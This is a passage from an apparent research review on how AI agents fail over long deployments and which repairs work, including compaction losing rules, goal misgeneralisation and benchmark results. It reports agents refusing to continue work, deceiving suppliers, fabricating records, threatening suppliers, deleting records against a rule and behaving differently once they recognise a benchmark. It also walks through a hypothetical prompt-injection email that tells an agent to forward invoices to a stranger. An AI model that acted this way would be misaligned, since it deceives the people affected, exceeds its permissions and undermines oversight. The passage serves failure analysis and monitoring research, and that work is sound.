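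Langosco and colleagues' formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn a low reward in the new environment, and its path $\tau$ must satisfy, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of that path under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability under a mixture of mechanical behaviours with no goal. The inequality excludes an agent that merely gets stuck or moves at random.

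In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a definition that also covers language models. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of achieving the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They count a model as capable of a task if a small adjustment, such as a different prompt, would make it do the task well. Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

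They relate the two kinds of failure using three objectives from Ortega and colleagues. The *ideal* objective is what the designers have in mind, the *design* objective is what they use to build the system, and the *revealed* objective is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralisation from a gap between the design and revealed objectives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both gaps at once.

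To tell goal misgeneralisation from a faulty specification, an investigator has to know what the specification was. Shah and colleagues leave open which of the two occurred in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its training was supposed to make it harmless. If its trainers had mostly rewarded harmless answers, this was goal misgeneralisation. But they had been told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the specification was at fault.

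### Four things that can come apart

These definitions compare a system with its objective at one moment. Over months, intentions change and text drops out of the context, so it helps to separate four things:

- **Intended:** what the agent's principals (the people it acts for) want it to do now.
- **Written:** what they wrote down at deployment, or the current version if they have since amended it.
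- **Visible:** what the agent can see of that text at a given step.
- **Done:** what the agent does.

This decomposition is a synthesis, not a published scheme. It extends Ortega's three objectives by attaching a date to the intention and by separating the written text from the part that reaches the agent. The second change matters more for instructions to a language model than for a reward function used in training, because compaction can shorten only the instructions.

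Four cases follow, each with a gap in a different place. Telling the first two apart also requires the original intention.

| Case | Written text against original intention | Written text against present intention | Visible text against written text | Action against visible text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start, exposed late | Differs | Differs | Matches | Matches |
| Stale | Matches | Differs | Matches | Matches |
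| Lost from view | Matches | Matches | Differs | Matches |
| Visible but not followed | Matches | Matches | Matches | Differs |

### Wrong from the start and exposed late

Suppose a company asks an agent to keep its shared drive in order, and the instructions include "clear out old files". In the first month the agent deletes empty folders and repeated downloads. By the third month there are none left, so it starts deleting draft contracts that nobody has opened for a year. Neither its instructions nor its reading of them has changed. The vagueness did no harm at first because every reading of "old files" covered the repeated downloads. The trigger is self-generated because the agent's own work used up the easy cases.

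Wang and colleagues describe a similar over-extension within a single job in their study of long tasks. A user asked an agent to change the permissions on a set of files "except those of mine". The phrase left it unclear which files belonged to the user, and the agent changed the permissions on everything. Their scheme puts ill-defined instructions in the same category as instructions the agent only partly understood. These need separate categories because the person who wrote the instruction has to fix the first kind of failure, and the agent's developer has to fix the second. An engineer can find out which applies by rerunning the job with a precise sentence, such as "delete only empty folders and exact copies". If the agent then deletes only those, the original wording was at fault. A more cautious agent might have asked what "old" meant, which is a good reason to prefer one, but the instruction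 would still have been incomplete.

Extensive testing can miss a gap like this. If the written and the intended instructions disagree in one session out of 200, a test of 100 randomly chosen sessions has a 61 per cent chance ($0.995^{100}$) of missing the disagreement. Designers also cannot write down everything they take for granted, because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, the false assumptions behind a specification are often details that never occurred to the designer. Their hypothetical example is a traffic management system whose specification tacitly assumes that the routing software has no security holes.

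The agent that made its social media posts more toxic to attract attention also belongs in this class, because its objective never accounted for toxicity.

### Stale because intentions changed

In another invented case, a user tells a household assistant in January to keep dairy out of her meals because her doctor advised it. The doctor lifts the restriction in June, but in July the assistant is still removing cheese from her shopping lists.

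If she never told the assistant about the change, the written specification is stale, and reading it better would not help. The assistant could only ask her, or she could have put a review date on the restriction. If she did tell the assistant, but the harness never updated the stored preference and only that preference reaches the context, the amendment is lost from view. If both statements are in the context and the assistant acts on the older one, it is failing to follow a visible instruction. All three failures produce the same shopping list, so an engineer has to check the stored text and the assembled context to distinguish them.

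These failures often go unnoticed, because a dinner without cheese looks like a good dinner. The assistant may also have a reason to hesitate before dropping the restriction. If a needless restriction reduces the user's enjoyment by 1 unit per meal and an illness would reduce it by 100, the assistant should serve dairy only when it is more than 99 per cent sure that she may eat it. A clear statement about what the doctor said should be enough to meet that threshold, but a vague remark about missing pizza should not.

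Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that seems to have a stale specification but has actually learned the wrong goal. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learned to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, which were nearly always in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and it tries to talk her into a restaurant anyway. The intended goal, to arrange meetings where Alice prefers, has not changed, but the assistant learned to book restaurants instead. Updating a stale specification would fix it, but this assistant ignored the update Alice gave it when she asked for a video call.

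### Lost from view: specification or robustness?

After compaction, the database assistant could no longer see the rule about Olsen. The rule was correct, and the operator still wanted the assistant to obey it. This failure is hard to classify because there are good arguments for calling it either a specification failure or a robustness failure.

The case for calling it a specification failure is that nothing conveyed the rule to the model after compaction. CSET's brief on specification defines the term as the task of conveying to a system what its designers would like it to do. Leike and colleagues' test gives the same result with the text the model could see as $R$. The summary's instruction was to delete records, but the operator wanted deletions only with approval, so $R \neq R^*$. Leike and colleagues add that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, because an agent that overcomes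 them earns more reward. A faulty reward function gives the agent no such incentive. The assistant had a specification problem in this respect, since nothing in its summary gave it a reason to look for a missing rule, and greater capability might not have prevented the deletions.

The case for calling this a robustness failure treats the agent and its harness as one system. The operator gave that system a clear rule, and it stopped complying when its history grew long, which is an ordinary condition of use. Such noncompliance is the first of the two ways to fail that Avizienis and colleagues describe. Chen's experiments on compaction support this view, because pinning the exact words of each rule ended the violations without any rewriting of the rules.

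The choice of label affects what people repair:

| Diagnosis | Repair it suggests | What the repair would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specification failure | Rewrite the rule more clearly and add missing cases | Compaction can remove a clear rule as easily as a vague one |
| Robustness failure of the model | Train the model on longer and more varied tasks | The model that acts cannot follow a rule it cannot see |
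| Robustness failure of the harness | Pin the rule and test the agent after compaction | Nobody can pin a rule that was never written down |
| Assurance failure | Show the operator which rules remain after each compaction | The operator has to read the list |

The two sides are describing different systems. In Avizienis and colleagues' terms, a component can fail while the error remains inside the larger system. The summariser failed when it left out the rule, so the acting model received a faulty specification even though the agent as a whole had received a sound one. Robustness is therefore the better label for the deployed agent, provided that engineers look for the weakness in the harness as well as the model.

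The developers' prompt for the summariser is also a specification, and it is incomplete if it never mentions users' rules. A better prompt may not be enough, though. Salle and colleagues found that summaries left out many constraints even when the prompt asked for them.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the diagnosis should determine the remedy. Their categories can overlap, so they may trace a planning error to a forgotten constraint. They would then have the agent track constraints explicitly instead of training it on more planning examples.

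Tracking and pinning instructions can cause failures when intentions change. Suppose compaction had dropped the dairy restriction in June. The assistant would have started buying cheese at the right time by accident, and an engineer who later restored and pinned every lost instruction would have brought the failure back. Each pinned rule therefore needs an owner who can withdraw it.

### Visible but not followed

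An agent can also fail when the right instruction is in its context. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was filling in a contact form and had been told "do not invent personal info". It entered a made-up name and email address because it assumed placeholders were acceptable. An agent can make this mistake on its first day, so it counts as a failure that emerged over time only if the agent used to follow the instruction.

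Instructions that no longer apply accumulate over time. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *intent drift* for cases in which superseded parts of a user's intent still influence an agent's answer or tool use. The study converted automatically graded tasks into dialogues in which the user revises the request. In a calibration with 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more superseded and withdrawn information. Eight models also produced significantly fewer fully correct solutions from a changing dialogue than from a single message containing the same final task. That comparison matters most because it rules out the difficulty of the task as an explanation.

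One partial fix is to write out the requirements still in force before the model answers. Adding this step raised the average score on one test set from 0.367 to 0.467. For the household assistant, the list would include "dairy: allowed since June" and omit the January instruction.

A model may answer with an old value of something that has since changed, even though the current value is in its context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this *stale binding* in *When Context Changes*. In openly available models, they could recover the current value from the model's internal activity even when it answered with the old one. By testing components of models from two families, Qwen and Pythia, they traced the error to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text. Attention favoured the old values when the model produced its answer, and they could redirect it towards the current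 value without further training. Frontier reasoning models also failed to recover the current state, but the evidence about the mechanism comes from the open models.

Goal misgeneralisation is another reason why an agent may depart from a correct specification, and it can appear simply because the agent runs for longer than it did in training. Shah and colleagues built a small world in which an agent earns a point for each apple, loses one whenever a monster catches it, and can collect shields, which destroy monsters but earn nothing. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. Although the reward was correct throughout, the agent kept collecting shields after the first 25 steps, when it had often destroyed all the monsters, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on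 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and did not have this problem.

An engineer needs to know whether a failing agent is incompetent or is competently pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses actions by predicting and scoring their results. Better predictions would probably reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations. But if the agent's scores are systematically biased, better predictions will help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Upgrading to a stronger model could therefore make the second kind of failure worse.

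### Why shift and specification failure overlap

Distributional shift and specification failure often occur in the same incident because they describe different parts of it. Let $D_t$ be the set of situations in which the written specification, followed to the letter, would not produce what the principals want at time $t$. If an agent follows the text perfectly, its chance of failing on a given task is

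$$F_t = \sum_{x \in D_t} p_t(x)$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the probability of meeting situation $x$. The specification and the principals' present intentions determine $D_t$, and the world determines $p_t$. This formula is again a synthesis.

Suppose the database assistant has a rule to keep the newer of two duplicate records. At deployment the older record is correct in 1 per cent of pairs, and nobody notices the mistakes. Then the company buys a competitor and imports its outdated customer list, and the import stamps every record with that day's date. The older record is now correct in 30 per cent of pairs. The error rate would have stayed at 1 per cent without the import, and the import would have done no harm if the rule had kept the record each customer had most recently confirmed. The import is therefore the trigger, and the fault is that the rule relies on dates to identify the better information.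 To prevent the errors, the company could change the rule or keep imported records away from the assistant.

A change of mind can also raise $F_t$ by enlarging $D_t$, even while $p_t$ stays the same. After the doctor lifts the dairy restriction, the user asks for the same meals as before, but the right response is different. In statistical terms this is a concept shift, so a stale specification also counts as a distributional shift. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise lists outdated information in an agent's persistent memory among the main mechanisms of distribution shift.

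An agent can cause the distributional shift by working hard at an imperfect objective. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, treats specification gaming and fragility to distributional shift as related failures. He describes one pattern in which the optimisation creates the conditions for a change of regime. The agent on the shared drive is a mild example, since it reached the draft contracts only because it had succeeded with everything else.

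CoinRun shows that the overlap is incomplete. The reward was correct, so $D_t$ was empty, but moving the coin exposed a gap between the reward and what the agent had learned. This can still be called a specification failure if the task specification includes the choice of training environment, as Krakovna and colleagues propose, because CoinRun's training levels did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. A commenter on *A misalignment taxonomy*, a forum post, objects that this reasoning turns any failure to generalise into a failure to specify. The commenter prefers to ask whether the objective departs from the intention or the system departs from the objective. Those questions are also more useful to an engineer, because the answers identify what to change.

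*SWE-Shift* (2026) tests coding agents by changing their workspace while they work on a task. In one family of tests, a constraint hidden at the start becomes visible partway through, so the agent meets a new situation and a fuller specification at the same time. Thirteen of 17 systems scored zero on this family. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.2 per cent, compared with 60.8 per cent on a family of tests about implementing what a user asks for. All 17 systems scored zero on two other families, one about tools or sessions that change and one about outdated evidence. Those two families therefore cannot rank the systems, and strict scoring may account for some of the zeros. The results still suggest that current agents adapt poorly when the rules or conditions of a job change after they have begun.

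*Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) handles distribution shift by editing the specification. A planner model links each pattern of failure to a gap in the system prompt, such as missing, ambiguous or overly broad guidance. An executor drafts the smallest changes needed to fill the gap. A verifier then checks for duplicated guidance and for conflicts, which are pairs of statements that apply to the same situation but cannot both be followed. This method would suit the rule about newer records, because the failures after the import show which sentence needs changing. The conflict check would not catch a lone instruction to avoid dairy, because no other sentence in the prompt contradicts it.

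## How the agent reacts and which repair works

Editing the instructions can repair a failure only after somebody notices it, and how soon that happens depends largely on how the agent reacts. An agent may react strongly to a problem that would have resolved itself, or keep working normally after doing irreversible damage. Its reaction is therefore a poor guide to which repair is needed, and engineers should record the reaction and the repair separately.

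### Six ways an agent can react

Suppose the database assistant tries to save a merged record, but a colleague has locked the table for ten minutes and the database returns an error. The following list of possible reactions is a synthesis.

| Reaction | What the assistant does | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Waits and saves the record later | Nothing, and she does not need to act |
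| Stops or asks for help | Leaves the record alone and asks what to do | Work has stopped, and why |
| Signals an error | Lists the record as unsaved and carries on with the others | Which record needs attention |
| Loops | Tries to save the same record 200 times | Nothing, until she looks at the log or the bill |
| Escalates into unrelated action | Writes to the database's supplier to report sabotage | Something is wrong, but not what |
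| Continues silently | Reports the record as merged | Nothing |

Avizienis and colleagues call a failure *signalled* if the system warns its users that the service is incorrect, and *unsignalled* if it does not. The warning mechanism can also fail, by missing a failure or raising a false alarm. An assistant that asks for help or lists the unsaved record signals the failure, while one that loops or continues silently does not. Escalation is harder to classify, because the agent's many messages may describe a problem that does not exist.

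Continuing silently can also lead to further failures, because a false note that the record is merged can become a self-generated trigger.

### How a late delivery derailed a business

Several of these reactions appeared in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent started with a vending machine and 500 dollars, and paid a fee of 2 dollars a day. The agent ordered stock by email and set prices, while a second agent, standing in for a human helper, filled the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

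Failures usually began with a misread delivery. The supplier's email gives an expected arrival date, and on that morning the agent assumes that the goods have come and tells the helper to stock them. But the delivery may arrive later in the day, so the helper reports an error. Checking again a few hours later would have solved the problem. The models did other things:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet**, in its shortest run, wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business, and announced that it had closed. When the simulation went on deducting the daily fee, it reported a financial crime to the FBI and then refused to continue.
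- **Claude 3.5 Haiku** checked the stock once, before the goods arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.
- **o3-mini** began to write out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.
- **Gemini 1.5 Pro** wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.
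- **Gemini 2.0 Flash** declared that the business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

Sonnet's closure notice was a false alarm in Avizienis and colleagues' sense. It reported the loss of a service that the agent could still have provided, and an operator who believed it would have looked for fraud or a technical breakdown. The situation was recoverable, since Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered with no outside help except a repeated instruction to carry on.

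Under this classification, the trigger for the spirals is probably self-generated, because the agent's false conclusion stayed in its context and shaped what it did next. Nobody tested this by correcting the conclusion and rerunning the simulation. In some runs, the agent never made a sale. Those agents had not met the standard before they failed, so their failures did not emerge over time, but they still show how agents react.

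Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits did not cause the failures. The context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, and across nine models the day it filled had a correlation of just 0.17 with the day sales stopped. For Sonnet, sales stopped an average of 51 days after the context filled. This is good evidence that a lengthening context does not explain everything, but it doesn't exclude accumulation. Once the context is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so a failure caused by lost information should come after that point.

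### Project Vend and newer models

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea in Project Vend, a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, the agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee and later said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When staff objected, it tried to alert the company's security team. It was 1 April, and the agent eventually concluded that somebody had altered it as an April Fools' joke. It recorded a meeting with security that had never happened, then went back to work. The agent recovered but left a false explanation in its notes, so an agent's own account of a failure is not reliable evidence of the cause.

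Andon Labs later installed more vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven, in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent started with 1,000 dollars, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. An order for a games console is valid, so the purchasing system may not have signalled a failure.

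Newer models do much better in simulation. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money left at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances of 15,515 dollars for GPT-6 Astra, 14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, 10,537 for Grok 4.7 and 9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best average in the original benchmark was 2,218 dollars, though the two versions differ too much for a direct comparison. Even GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of the 63,000 dollars that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make.

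Complete collapses also seem to have become rarer among the best models. In the original benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, but its worst run ended with 476 dollars and no sales. The *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard from Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's average over five runs with a margin of 1,074 dollars. If one of those runs had ended with nothing, the standard error alone would have been about 3,900 dollars.

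A high balance can hide other problems. Andon Labs found that all three new models it tested in September 2026 deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and denied terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This deception doesn't lower the score, which counts only money. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

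A more recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, came only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Andon Labs, says that the model recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the benchmark's paper. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed small orders and missed out on wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly justified, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. But because the model recognised the benchmark, a simulated test may not show how it would react to a real bankruptcy.

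### Reminding an agent that has gone off course

A harness can intervene while an agent is still working. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for coding agents at Meta. At regular intervals, a second model reads the record of the work so far. If it finds a problem, it adds a reminder to the agent's context, such as an instruction to stop rereading an unchanged file.

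Their classifiers found at least one problem in 29 per cent of about 43,000 recorded runs. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16 per cent of runs, repeatedly misused tools in 14 per cent, made changes nobody had requested in 7 per cent and got stuck in loops in 5 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13 per cent of runs against 19) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6 per cent against 2.2).

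Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 91 per cent of runs with a single reminder and 79 per cent of runs with several. The first figure overstates how well a single reminder works, because an agent that fails to recover is likely to receive another, which moves it into the second group. The rate across both groups is 85 per cent. Some of those agents would have recovered without a reminder. The judge, another language model, assessed only the next 15 steps and did not check whether the finished work was correct.

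In randomised comparisons, reminders helped, but by far less than recovery rates of 85 or 91 per cent suggest. Checks found problems 18.6 per cent of the time without reminders and 15.1 per cent with them. In a 15-day trial, engineers had to step in 4.2 per cent less often per session with reminders. When agents did not recover, it was most often because they ignored the reminder.

### Remove, retry, replicate or rejuvenate

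Software engineering offers four remedies for failures that a reminder cannot fix, each suited to a kind of bug. Engineers *remove* a Bohrbug, because it will return whenever its conditions do. When a Mandelbug causes a failure, they can *retry* the operation, since the conditions may have passed, or *replicate* the system so that a second copy takes over. For aging-related bugs, they *rejuvenate* the system by restarting it before small errors build up into a failure. All four can work for agents, but the last three need some care.

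Retrying works if the cause has gone, as with the locked table, or if the failure was due to chance in sampling. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten will fail twice in a row only 1 per cent of the time if the attempts are independent. They often aren't, because the agent sees its failed attempt in the context and may continue the pattern. Before retrying, the harness should restore the state from before the first attempt. It also has to check whether that attempt failed, since a payment can go through even if the confirmation gets lost.

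Replication also depends on the copies making independent errors. If three copies each make a mistake 10 per cent of the time and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 2.8 per cent. But three copies of the database assistant that share a summary that omits the rule about Olsen would probably all vote to delete the records. At least one copy would have to read the original history instead.

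Rejuvenation reduces the risk only if the hazard rate rises with running time. Suppose an agent's chance of failing is 1 per cent in its first session and rises by one percentage point in each session after that. The agent then has a 43 per cent chance of failing within ten sessions, or 26 per cent if the operator restarts it after the fifth. With a constant hazard of 2 per cent per session, the risk is 18 per cent with or without a restart.

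Restarting an agent may erase what it has learned, which was not a problem when restarting a Patriot battery. The database assistant would have no information about Olsen if it restarted with an empty memory, and it would still lack the rule if it restarted from its latest summary. A useful restart therefore has to load a checked set of instructions and facts. An operator can schedule restarts at fixed intervals or after a certain number of compactions, which is a more direct sign of lost information than elapsed time.

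### Three types of drift

None of these remedies undoes what the agent has already done to the outside world. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) bases its classification on that problem. "Drift" in this paper means a departure from the task within a single run, not a change from a baseline over weeks.

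They divide each step $i$ into reads $R_i$, which leave the world as it was, and writes $W_i$, which alter it. A task usually has several acceptable solutions. Drift begins at step $d$ if the agent's earlier steps match at least one of them, and every acceptable solution differs from the agent's run at step $d$ or later. (Taken literally, steps before the real departure also meet this definition, so the onset must be the last step that does.) There are three types:

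- **Type I, transient read drift:** $W_i = \varnothing$ for all $i \geq d$, and the cause is unlikely to recur. It is enough to restore the message history to a point before $d$ and run the agent again.
- **Type II, persistent read drift:** again $W_i = \varnothing$ for all $i \geq d$, but the cause is still there. The agent also needs a record of the cause, or it will probably go wrong in the same way.
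- **Type III, write drift:** $W_i \neq \varnothing$ for some $i \geq d$. Somebody has to reverse the writes as well as roll back the agent. If even one write is irreversible, a person must take over.

A write is irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state with the operations and information it has at the time of recovery. This depends on the agent's access as much as on the action. The database company can restore its 412 records from a backup, but the deletions are irreversible for an assistant that cannot reach the backup.

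A hypothetical email agent can illustrate all three types. A user asks it to list her unpaid invoices, and it works correctly up to step 5.

In the first version, it misreads "unpaid" as "unread" at step 6 and opens four newsletters. The harness restores the messages as they were after step 5, and the second attempt will probably succeed. (If the mail program marks opened messages as read, even this run contains a write, though a harmless one.)

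In the second version, the agent opens a message at step 6 in which an outsider tells any AI reading it to look through the user's contracts, and the agent starts to read them. A rollback alone would achieve little, because the message would still be in the inbox and the agent would open it again. The harness also has to warn the agent that the user did not write those instructions.

In the third version, the message tells the agent to archive all invoices and email one of them to a stranger. The agent archives 12 invoices and emails one. It can move the 12 back if a log shows where they came from, but it can't unsend the email, so a person has to decide what to do. The agent will also need the warning before it resumes, since the message is still there. This is easy to overlook because the classification separates transient from persistent causes only when there are no writes.

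### Searching backwards for the damage

To decide which type has occurred, El Hamraoui and colleagues use a small language model that works backwards through the run. A separate detector first marks a suspected onset. The model then examines one step at a time:

1. It decides whether the step fits the task.
2. If the step does not fit, it lists the writes that succeeded and the reads that had nothing to do with the task.
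3. If there were writes, it looks up the applications' documentation and sorts the writes into reversible and irreversible.
4. It moves to the previous step, and stops once a set number of steps in a row fit the task.
5. It either rolls the agent back to just before the earliest bad step or sends a report to a person.

Suppose the detector marks step 9 in the third email case, and the search stops after two good steps in a row. The model finds that steps 9 through 6 do not fit the task but steps 5 and 4 do. It reports the archived and sent messages to a person.

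This search can miss damage because it never looks at steps after the one the detector marked. If the detector correctly marks step 6 but the agent archives the invoices at step 8, the model will find no writes and wrongly approve a rollback. To avoid this, the harness must stop the agent as soon as the detector raises an alarm, or start the search at the agent's last step. The method also assumes that drift is continuous, so two good steps in the middle would end the search too soon.

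El Hamraoui and colleagues tested Types I and II on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications such as email and payments. They caused the drift by planting an instruction for a different task. Their success rates correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

| | Type I, GPT-4o agent | Type II, GPT-4o agent | Type II, GPT-4o-mini agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 14 | 17 | 8 |
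| Drift without recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery by a small trained model | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Recovery by the same model as the agent | 13 | 18 | 5 |

With GPT-4o as the agent, recovery restored most of the lost performance. The differences between the two recovery models are less certain, because GPT-4o without drift completed 14 tasks in one comparison and 17 in the other. GPT-4o-mini benefited less because it often failed to use the warning after a rollback. The small recovery model needed training for its role, since an untrained version recovered none of the Type I tasks.

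The tests did not cover full recovery from Type III. The system cannot yet reverse a write, so it refers every case that involves one to a person, even when a single command could undo it. That suits an agent that mostly reads, but the database assistant's job is to merge and delete records, so a person would have to handle nearly all its failures. The experiments also used only planted instructions, which count as a change trigger, so they provide no direct evidence about failures from accumulation or from the agent's own mistakes.

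### When deeper state keeps the change

A rollback can restore the message history without undoing other changes to the agent, such as notes in its long-term memory. Suppose the email agent, while following the outsider's message, saves a note that the user wants copies of invoices sent to an outside accountant. The harness restores the message history and adds a warning about the message, but the note remains. A month later, the agent finds the note and forwards the next batch of invoices.

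A search through the run may miss the note, depending on how the agent's memory works. If the agent saved the note with a tool, it counts as a write and the case goes to a person. If the harness updates the memory automatically at the end of each session, there may be no tool call to find. In Tallam's reversal experiment, part of a change in style remained after the self-description was restored, which hints at the same problem.

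To roll an agent back, the harness should restore its context, memory and instructions to the same checkpoint. An agent that paid a bill after the checkpoint will not remember the payment and may pay again. Before it resumes, it needs a record of what has happened in the world since then, without the reasoning that led it astray. To check the repair, engineers can give the same probes to the restored agent and to an untouched copy from the checkpoint. A consistent difference that the new record doesn't explain would suggest that part of the agent's state was not rolled back.

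### Lessons from an underwater vehicle

Robots that work far from people have to cope with failures that nobody can repair on the spot. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, developed a classification for this purpose from reports on 445 deployments of Sentry, a deep-sea research vehicle. They intend it to help a robot monitor its own work and plan around failures. Each failure has three parts:

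- **Cause:** hardware, software, the environment or human error.
- **Condition:** what else was true before, during or after the failure, whether the failure was constant or intermittent, and whether the condition caused it or merely coincided with it.
- **Effect:** the mission ended (*abortive*), the vehicle departed from its expected behaviour (*deviative*), or nothing noticeable has happened yet but performance may suffer later (*degradative*).

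Knowing the condition that activates a fault helps most in choosing a response. On one dive, a methane sensor attached to the outside of Sentry created so much uneven drag that the vehicle wandered off its planned lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. The operators limited later surveys to that speed, which avoided the condition without removing the fault. Similarly, an agent's operator could end each session before the context fills up, even if nobody has yet repaired the harness.

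The same part of the classification helps prevent hasty conclusions about the cause of a failure. Thierauf and Scheutz describe a sensor that always stops working partway through a dive. Depth seems to be the cause, but somebody may have set the sensor to switch off after a certain time. A stronger casing would fix the problem only if the sensor had flooded.

Of the 445 deployments, 253 had no problems, 168 departed from the plan but completed the mission, and 24 ended early. So 43 per cent had at least one failure event, but in seven out of eight of those deployments the vehicle or its operators overcame it. The 43 per cent includes changes of plan for reasons such as bad weather, so it is not a breakdown rate. The labels are also uncertain, because the two language models that assigned them agreed on only 68 per cent of the detailed categories, and the researchers settled the rest by hand.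 The researchers found that no cause accounted for a majority of failures, but they do not give each cause's share. They have not yet tested whether a robot that uses the classification recovers more often.

### How closely to watch an agent

The damage an agent could do also determines how much effort to spend on catching failures early. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, by researchers from companies, universities and policy organisations, recommends automated monitors that can halt an agent or call a person while it is working. It names three criteria for how robust the monitoring should be:

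- **Stakes:** how serious a failure could be. Scheduling a meeting has low stakes, and handling financial data has high ones.
- **Reversibility:** how easily somebody can undo the action. The report counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design allows it to do. Persistent memory and a free choice of tools make failures subtler and more likely to spread.

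These criteria suggest monitoring the email agent lightly while it searches the inbox and checking before it sends anything, because a later check would be too late to stop the message to the stranger. The database assistant needs a check before each batch of deletions, and its persistent memory is a reason to inspect its notes between sessions too. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can be expensive and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures. The criteria come from reasoning and from experience in other safety-critical industries, not from a trial with agents.

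### Matching the repair to the trigger

Reversibility determines how urgently people must act, but the trigger usually determines which repair will last. The table below is a synthesis. An experiment or documented incident supports each cell marked "Tested", though several of those tests were small or artificial. The other cells rest on reasoning alone.

| Repair | Accumulation | Self-generated | Change |
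|---|---|---|---|
| Try again from the same state | Untested: unlikely to work, as the information is still missing | Untested: may work after a chance error | Untested: should work if the change was temporary |
| Remind the agent of its task | Untested: should work if the reminder includes what was lost | Tested: problems such as loops became somewhat rarer (Nanda and colleagues) | Untested: should work if the reminder describes the change |
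| Restart with a clean context | Untested: should work if the rules and facts exist elsewhere | Tested: models made fewer errors when they saw only recent turns (Sinha and colleagues) | Untested: unlikely to work while the change remains |
| Roll back the messages and record the cause | Untested: may only delay the failure until the history grows again | Untested: should work if memory and the world are unaffected | Tested: worked for many tasks with planted instructions (El Hamraoui and colleagues) |
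| Put lost text back and pin it | Tested: violations fell to zero (Chen) | Untested: unlikely to work if the text is wrong rather than missing | Untested: may bring back an outdated rule |
| Correct the stored memories | Untested: should work if rewriting distorted them | Tested: a driving agent improved with corrected examples (Xiong and colleagues) | Tested: agents recovered after replacing outdated records (Yin and Du) |
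| Reverse the outside change | Untested: unlikely to restore what was lost | Untested: unlikely to work | Tested in incidents: Anthropic withdrew or corrected faulty updates to Claude Code |

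## Testing the classification on incidents and against other taxonomies

Most of the evidence for matching repairs to triggers comes from experiments, in which researchers know what they changed. After a real incident, investigators have to work backwards from whatever records survive. A useful classification must let them assign a class from those records, and different people must assign the same case to the same class. Cases that need different repairs must also fall into different classes.

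Researchers usually measure this consistency with *Cohen's kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

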